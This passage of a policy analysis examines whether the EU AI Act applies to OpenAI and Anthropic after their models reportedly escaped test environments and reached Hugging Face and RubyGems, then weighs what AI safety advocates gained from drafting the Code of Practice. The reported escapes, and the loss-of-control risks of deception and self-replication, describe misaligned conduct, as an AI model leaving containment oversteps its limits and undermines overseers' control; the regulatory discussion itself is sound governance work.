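In October the Commission had not opened a formal inquiry into either company. A request for information comes before any formal case and need not lead to one. Euronews wrote that the EU "is investigating" the two companies, which is fair in the everyday sense, but other outlets made it sound like a formal step. Punto Informatico's headline, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission was opening an inquiry.

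On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company or announced any order or fine. Opening proceedings would begin a case that could end in a finding that a company had broken the law.

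### Does the Act cover a model under test?

All of these incidents happened during tests, and the Act has two exemptions for research. One covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article about health care, emphasises the word "sole", which makes this exemption hard for a commercial developer to use, because a model that a company sells or means to sell has another purpose. Academics can't rely on it completely either. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper for machine-learning researchers, warns that those who publish their models on platforms such as GitHub may be liable under the Act.

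The other exemption suits OpenAI and Anthropic better. It covers research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a product goes on sale. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test that ended on other companies' servers took place in the real world, whatever its designers intended. The companies could answer that real-world testing means a trial planned for outside the laboratory, and that nobody planned this. Their interpretation is closer to the ordinary meaning of "testing".

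The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would seem to have no effect. A company could reply that the word still requires it to review, before selling a model, the risks that arose while building it. But the duty to notify the Commission of a large model can also arise during training. Both provisions suggest that legislators thought the law could apply to a model before its first sale.

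The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. The Court of Justice could reject this interpretation of the Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the code, whose duties likewise begin before release. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the two companies kept their commitments under it. The code would help the Commission show what careful risk management looks like, but it can't make the Act apply to a model that the exemption excludes.

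### A model already on sale

The exemption for testing before release does not cover a model that customers can already buy. Stan identified one of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face breach as Sol, the company's flagship. The unsigned article on Anthropic names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. If these accounts are correct, each company was testing at least one model from a commercial line.

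A company might argue that the tested version differed from the one on sale, for instance because it had fewer safeguards. That defence looks weak under the Commission's guidelines, which treat a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. But if Anthropic never meant to release the internal research model, the Act would cover it only under the broadest reading.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could also be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach is promising for models on sale. Article 55 requires providers to test those models, so a company would struggle to present its tests to the AI Office as compliance with the Act and then claim they are exempt research when they go wrong.

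The outcome would depend on facts that the public does not have:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Was the model on the EU market on the day of the test? | If it was, the exemption for testing before release cannot apply |
| If not, did the company intend to sell it? | A model made only for research may be outside the Act altogether |
| Had the company considered that a model might escape, and prepared for it? | The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent breaches |
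| Were organisations or users in the EU affected? | The duties concern systemic risks at EU level, and Hugging Face is an American company |
| Did any failing continue after 2 August 2026? | The Commission's power to impose fines began on that day |

Answers to the Commission's autumn questions about effects in the EU and changes to risk assessment would help to settle some of this. Timing may be the most difficult issue. The companies' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Hugging Face breach and the three Anthropic incidents all happened before the Commission could fine anyone. A company would object to a fine for something that was over by then. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failing that continued, such as a risk assessment that remained inadequate into the autumn.

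Gori raised a related problem from the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it. The AI Act's negligence test points to the second approach, since a company can be negligent about something it did not want to happen.

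### What the companies had to report

Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, according to an earlier story linked in Euractiv's August article. But the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after publishing its blog post or at about the same time.

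OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act required. This could become the simplest case for the Commission to bring, because it would not have to judge the quality of a risk assessment. It would have to show that the incident was serious enough to report and that the reporting duty applied during testing. If the Commission agrees that a report was due, it has already accepted that the duty applied during testing.

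Anthropic's position depends on what it knew and when. The earliest of its three incidents reportedly dates from April, but the company began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. If Anthropic neither knew nor suspected anything before the review, a report in late July could have been on time. But the company would then have to explain why it took about three months to notice the first incident.

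### Do the rules suit autonomous agents?

Critics of the Act doubt that a law about products can deal with agents that cause harm before there is a product. Pandit considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but pointed out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Withdrawing a model from customers also does not affect the copy in the laboratory, which was the one that got out. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate".

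Some technology companies have called the rules outdated. In her Reuters interview, Virkkunen replied that legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring, none of which depends on a particular kind of AI. The Commission had given a similar answer in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Von der Leyen offered to bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace, but a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

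Virkkunen is right about what the rules cover. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the AI Office's powers extend to the models behind AI agents, and that providers of these models must address risks including loss of control. A year before the incidents, the code had already made it compulsory to address that risk.

The rules are less detailed about what a company must do to keep an agent inside a test environment. The safety chapter's detailed testing rules mostly cover how to measure a model's abilities. The chapter also encourages testing versions with few safeguards, which may even make a test more dangerous if the environment fails to contain the agent.

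Pandit wants regulators to spell out the measures they could require, potentially including limits on a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problems. The AI Office's existing powers could cover such limits, but for a model that is not yet on the market, it would first have to win the argument about the exemption. Benifei told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He also wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible companies, which suggests that even a defender of the Act thinks its present wording leaves some questions open.

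## What did AI safety advocates gain from working on the code?

Eight of the safety chapter's nine drafters had previously worked on testing or governing advanced AI, and the ninth, Marietje Schaake, came from technology policy more broadly. The drafters served as independent experts, but advocates who wanted stricter testing sent their comments to people who already knew the research.

### Who took part, and at what cost

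Two of the vice-chairs came from AI safety organisations, Markus Anderljung from GovAI and Daniel Privitera from the KIRA Center. Campos names METR and RAND among the participants. The final text mentions RAND's report on securing model weights as guidance a company can refer to when describing its defences. METR worked more on putting the code into practice. It wrote a sample Framework based on the third draft, then updated it for the final code and put it in the public domain, so any developer can copy it (METR, 2025).

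Other groups argued from outside. Amin Oueslati of The Future Society co-wrote a proposal on outside evaluation, and Pour Demain pressed for more enforcement staff. The Future of Life Institute had warned in 2021 that the draft Act ignored general-purpose models, and it kept up its advocacy after the code was finished. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) comments on the Commission's procedures for testing models and fining providers.

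Safety groups were a small part of those who worked on the code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists AI safety experts as one of several groups among more than 1,000 contributors.

What all this cost is unclear. The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid, so their employers or funders presumably bore much of the expense. Campos describes ten months of "pretty intense drafting", but neither he nor the other contributors who have written about the process give hours, staff numbers or grants. If each of the nine drafters had worked half-time for those ten months, which is only a guess, they would have spent:

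9 × 0.5 × 10/12 = 3.75 years of work

Written comments, meetings and earlier work on the Act would add to that, but the total was probably still small next to what the companies spend on lawyers and lobbyists. The larger loss may be that people such as Yoshua Bengio could have spent those months on research that few others can do.

### What advocates asked for and what they got

The best evidence of safety advocates' influence is a confidential joint paper by unnamed model providers, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is now in the German parliament's lobby register. It lists the changes the companies wanted to the second draft. Where the final text goes against their wishes, either someone else persuaded the chairs or the chairs had already made up their minds.

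| Provision | What safety advocates favoured | What the providers' paper asked for | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A compulsory risk | No change | Compulsory |
| Risk estimation | Estimates of probability and severity | No specific change | Compulsory, but one word such as "moderate" can be enough |
| Outside evaluation | Required by default | Optional | Required by default, with two exceptions |
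| Risk governance | Risk owners, separate monitoring and internal audit | Freedom to organise as they like | Clear responsibilities required, with this structure as one accepted way |
| Publication of outside findings | Freedom for evaluators to publish | The company decides | The company can normally delay publication by 30 business days at most |

Safety advocates' clearest gain was on outside evaluation. The second draft required it if a company lacked the expertise or could not show that its model added no new risk. The providers wanted it to be optional, and encouraged only when both conditions applied. The chairs instead made it the default.

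Safety organisations can't take all the credit for that, because scientists, digital rights groups and the chief executive of Anthropic wanted the same thing. In March 2025, the human rights organisation WITNESS objected to what it saw as the third draft's retreat from default third-party evaluation. The providers also got part of what they wanted. The exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" follows their argument about added risk. They had called deep access to a model's internals a "red line", and the final code lets them give evaluators access to a released model through an API.

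During drafting, advocates probably had less influence on whether the code included loss of control. The Act's preamble already mentioned problems of control and alignment with human intent, so any drafters would have had reason to include the risk. The chairs made it compulsory and defined it using terms familiar from safety research, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. If advocates deserve credit for its place in EU law, it may be for their part in the earlier negotiations on the Act, to which Uuk and others contributed.

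CDT (2024) opposed that choice, complaining that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over evidence of harm to fundamental rights. Discrimination later left the compulsory list while loss of control stayed. The providers' paper suggests that pressure from companies could explain this, without safety groups having opposed the rights groups. The companies asked for discrimination to be removed, arguing that it depends on how a customer uses a model and is hard to measure in the model itself. They also noted that the chairs had themselves raised the possibility in the feedback form.

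Risk estimation is the provision closest to SaferAI's own work, which Campos said includes risk modelling and risk estimation. A legal requirement creates demand for that work, which gives him a reason to rate the provision highly. But he also has a good argument for it, because a test score means little until someone estimates how much harm it implies.

The governance rules surprised Campos most. They are based on a division of roles that other industries call three lines of defence. The providers' paper said the code should not dictate reporting lines or audit functions. The chairs compromised by making the three lines of defence one accepted way to comply and letting companies choose another.

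Advocates also lost some arguments. Campos calls the loss of binding whistleblower protection one of the code's biggest failures and suspects that a large company pushed for the change, though he says he is not sure. Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours to safety work. The final code requires only "appropriate" resources.

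Safety advocates also gained little on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In spring 2025 a contributor to an online AI safety forum complained that the third draft did not mention it. Another participant, who worked for a safety organisation, replied that the methods were not yet good enough to prescribe and that the code set goals rather than techniques. The final text names poor explainability as a possible source of risk but does not require companies to study a model's internals. That was sensible, because a company could have met such a requirement with an analysis that revealed nothing useful.

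### How much credit to believe

Contributors have an interest in claiming influence, since they have to justify their work to members and funders. The most detailed public count comes from a professional society for computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), it made twelve recommendations on the first draft. Two months later, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) reported that the second draft had integrated eight of them. The remaining four asked the chairs to:

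- keep strictly to companies that develop models, leaving out those that deploy them;
- explain which safeguards should also apply to less risky models;
- stop treating the automation of AI research as a systemic risk;
- replace the word "deployment" with "release".

The count is generous because it includes a recommendation to involve experts from the relevant fields in evaluations, which the committee itself noted the draft referred to only indirectly. Several other accepted points were modest, such as making clear that the code covers more than text and image models. Hundreds of others also sent comments, so a match between a recommendation and the next draft does not show whose comment caused the change.

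By July 2025 the claim had become vaguer. ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that "several" recommendations were in the final code. At least one more recommendation matches the code. In January the committee had suggested keeping a register of incidents for perhaps five years, and the code requires companies to keep records of serious incidents for at least that long, although five years is a common period in such rules.

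ACM's list is also a poor measure of what safety advocates gained, because the committee opposed them on one important point. It argued that faster AI research should not count as a danger to European science. Many safety researchers, however, fear that models will speed up the development of their successors beyond anyone's control. The final code does not list automated research as a separate compulsory risk, but its definition of loss of control includes "autonomously creating or improving AI models".

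Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, joined all four working groups. According to its *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, the final text reflects most of the organisation's recommendations. It welcomed outside evaluation and the wider list of risks, but still wanted more detail on both and stronger legal protection for evaluators.

The drafters called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, though they were unlikely to be neutral about their own work. Most of the statement lists what the Commission still had to do, including setting up a unit to follow developments at the technical frontier. Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers that signatories gain a presumption of conformity with the Act. They do not, so he overstated the incentive to sign. He also thanked Campos and Lily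 Stelling, who have both published with SaferAI, for comments on his article, so their favourable verdicts are not fully independent of his.

### What earlier sceptics predicted

People in AI safety had argued for years about whether EU policy was worth their time. While the Act was still under negotiation, someone who had put much of their career into it set out on a public forum how the effort might fail:

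1. The rules could be so heavy that companies left the European market.
2. They could fail to spread abroad, which would matter because most leading developers are elsewhere.
3. They could turn into a formality like the cookie banners on European websites. The writer considered this the likeliest failure, partly because good ideas tend to disappear with each round of compromise.

The first prediction has not come true. All the large Western developers except Meta signed at least the safety chapter, and Meta did not leave the market. The second was partly right, since the American state laws have their own origins and some companies limit their new promises to Europe. The third could still come true. For example, the separate compliance documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote may have little effect on their release decisions. The compromises removed the whistleblower rules and performance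 indicators, as the writer had feared, but the final code still makes outside evaluation the default.

In spring 2025, a more pessimistic commenter on another forum argued that strict rules would drive the leading companies to leave the EU or withhold their latest models. The rules would then achieve nothing if advanced AI was hard to control, because a dangerous system would be built elsewhere, and Europe would miss the benefits if it was easy to control. Others doubted that the companies would sign a code with unpopular measures such as third-party assessment.

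The companies did sign, with that measure still in the text. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute the whole argument. Following the code took little extra work for firms that already had safety teams. A company that believed it was months from a decisive lead over its rivals might care less about access to the European market, and nobody has tested how it would behave if the AI Office told it to stop.

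### The case for a high return

A few people wrote rules that are backed by a binding law and that nearly every leading Western developer has accepted. Advocates usually get only voluntary promises, and Campos gave an example of how those can fail. After making commitments to the White House in 2023, companies set up addresses for reporting flaws in their models. He recalled that someone later tested the addresses and found that almost none of the companies fixed what was reported. Company representatives also told him, to his surprise, that they gave the code far higher priority than the promises made in Seoul.

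The code may also help researchers who had no part in writing it. Before the code, someone with a better way of testing a model had to persuade each company to adopt it. Because the code requires state-of-the-art methods, Campos thinks the AI Office could start asking for a good new method within eight to twelve months of noticing it. He also expects outside evaluators to gain bargaining power. A company could previously drop a critical evaluator and use none, but now it needs one for most new models. It can still choose a friendlier one, so this advantage depends on the AI Office checking whom companies pick.

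### The case for a low return

CSET judged that the code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". The most common objection is that companies were already doing much of what the code requires, and Stelling and colleagues did find precedents for most of the third draft's measures. The two findings are compatible, because a few companies can follow a practice before it becomes standard for all of them. Papadatos pointed out that no company's policy fully covered all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. On the day the code came out, CCIA Europe complained of a "disproportionate burden". Trade associations say this about many rules, but the complaint suggests that its members were not already doing everything the code requires.

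Secrecy is a more serious problem for advocates. Campos hoped the code would advance neglected subjects such as risk estimation, where each company had kept its methods to itself. As long as Model Reports stay confidential, other researchers can't learn from those methods or correct them. It helps that the AI Office can compare companies and raise its demands, but its staff is small.

Enforcement has also been slower than some supporters expected. In August 2025 Campos could imagine the AI Office fining Meta 3% or 4% of its revenue within a year to 18 months. That period ends in February 2027, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any model developer. Papadatos doubted that even large fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Neither point makes the work on the code worthless, since enforcement had begun only four months earlier. But some of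 the benefit depends on further work by advocates, and they should count that effort too.

The Act applies to any model sold in the EU, even if its developer is based elsewhere. A bigger gap than the developers' location is that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally, which may include some of the most dangerous. Campos thought the EU alone would struggle to make the worst companies manage risk well. He was more hopeful that it would improve best practice, which other governments could then copy.

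The remaining objection is that a few more advocates in California might have achieved as much as the work on the code did, since the state's SB 53 covers internal use, protects whistleblowers and makes companies publish their frameworks. Campos thought such laws complemented the code, and he named whistleblower protection and public transparency as subjects on which other jurisdictions could do better. That is a good reply for organisations in Brussels, which would have had little influence in Sacramento, but a weaker one for donors and for researchers who can work anywhere.

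### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation for one provision, such as outside evaluation by default, shows what these disagreements depend on. All the figures below are invented.

- **Cost:** 20 years of work at €150,000 each, or €3 million.
- **Chance that advocacy changed the provision:** 20%.
- **Chance that the AI Office enforces it:** 30%.
- **Value if enforced:** €100 million. This is the most that a donor concerned about AI safety would pay for the result, beyond what companies would have done anyway.

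The expected return is:

0.20 × 0.30 × €100 million = €6 million

That is twice the cost. With the same cost and probabilities, the effort breaks even if the enforced provision is worth:

€3 million ÷ (0.20 × 0.30) = €50 million

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Input | Low and high estimates | Return per €1 spent | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
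| Cost | €2 million to €6 million | €3.00 to €1.00 | €6 million |
| Chance that advocacy changed the provision | 5% to 50% | €0.50 to €5.00 | 10% |
| Chance of enforcement | 10% to 60% | €0.67 to €4.00 | 15% |
| Value if enforced | €10 million to €1 billion | €0.20 to €20.00 | €50 million |

Doubling the value or either probability doubles the return, so the result depends most on the input with the widest range of plausible estimates, which here is the value. Someone who thinks outside evaluation could prevent a catastrophe will find the work worthwhile even at poor odds, while someone who expects companies to hire evaluators anyway will not. Better records of hours and grants would hardly affect this disagreement.

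The calculation also has to include other uses of the money. If the same €3 million would have returned €9 million in an American state, the European work would have been worthwhile but still the worse choice. To match that return, the provision would have to be worth €150 million.

The odds of changing the provision differ greatly between participants. One forum contributor remarked in 2025 that AI safety was hardly under-represented, since nearly all the chairs and vice-chairs were respected governance researchers. If so, one more comment from safety advocates probably changed little. But a comment costs little enough that it can be worthwhile even at low odds. If a submission takes two months, or €25,000 of work, and has a 1% chance of changing the provision, its expected return would be €300,000, or twelve times its cost, with the other inputs unchanged.

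Multiplying the two probabilities can be misleading, however, because they may be linked. Advocates make the most difference to provisions that companies resist, and those may be the hardest to enforce. Suppose half of the provisions are of this kind, with a 40% chance that advocacy changed them and a 5% chance of enforcement. The other half are things companies were happy to accept, with a 0% chance that advocacy mattered and a 55% chance of enforcement. The averages are still 20% and 30%, but the average chance that advocacy changed a provision *and* the AI Office enforces it falls from 6% to 1%:

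(0.40 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.01

The expected return per provision is then €1 million, a third of the cost. Advocates therefore gain most if the AI Office enforces the provisions that companies tried to remove or weaken. It has at least begun to do so for outside evaluation, one of the subjects of its first formal requests.
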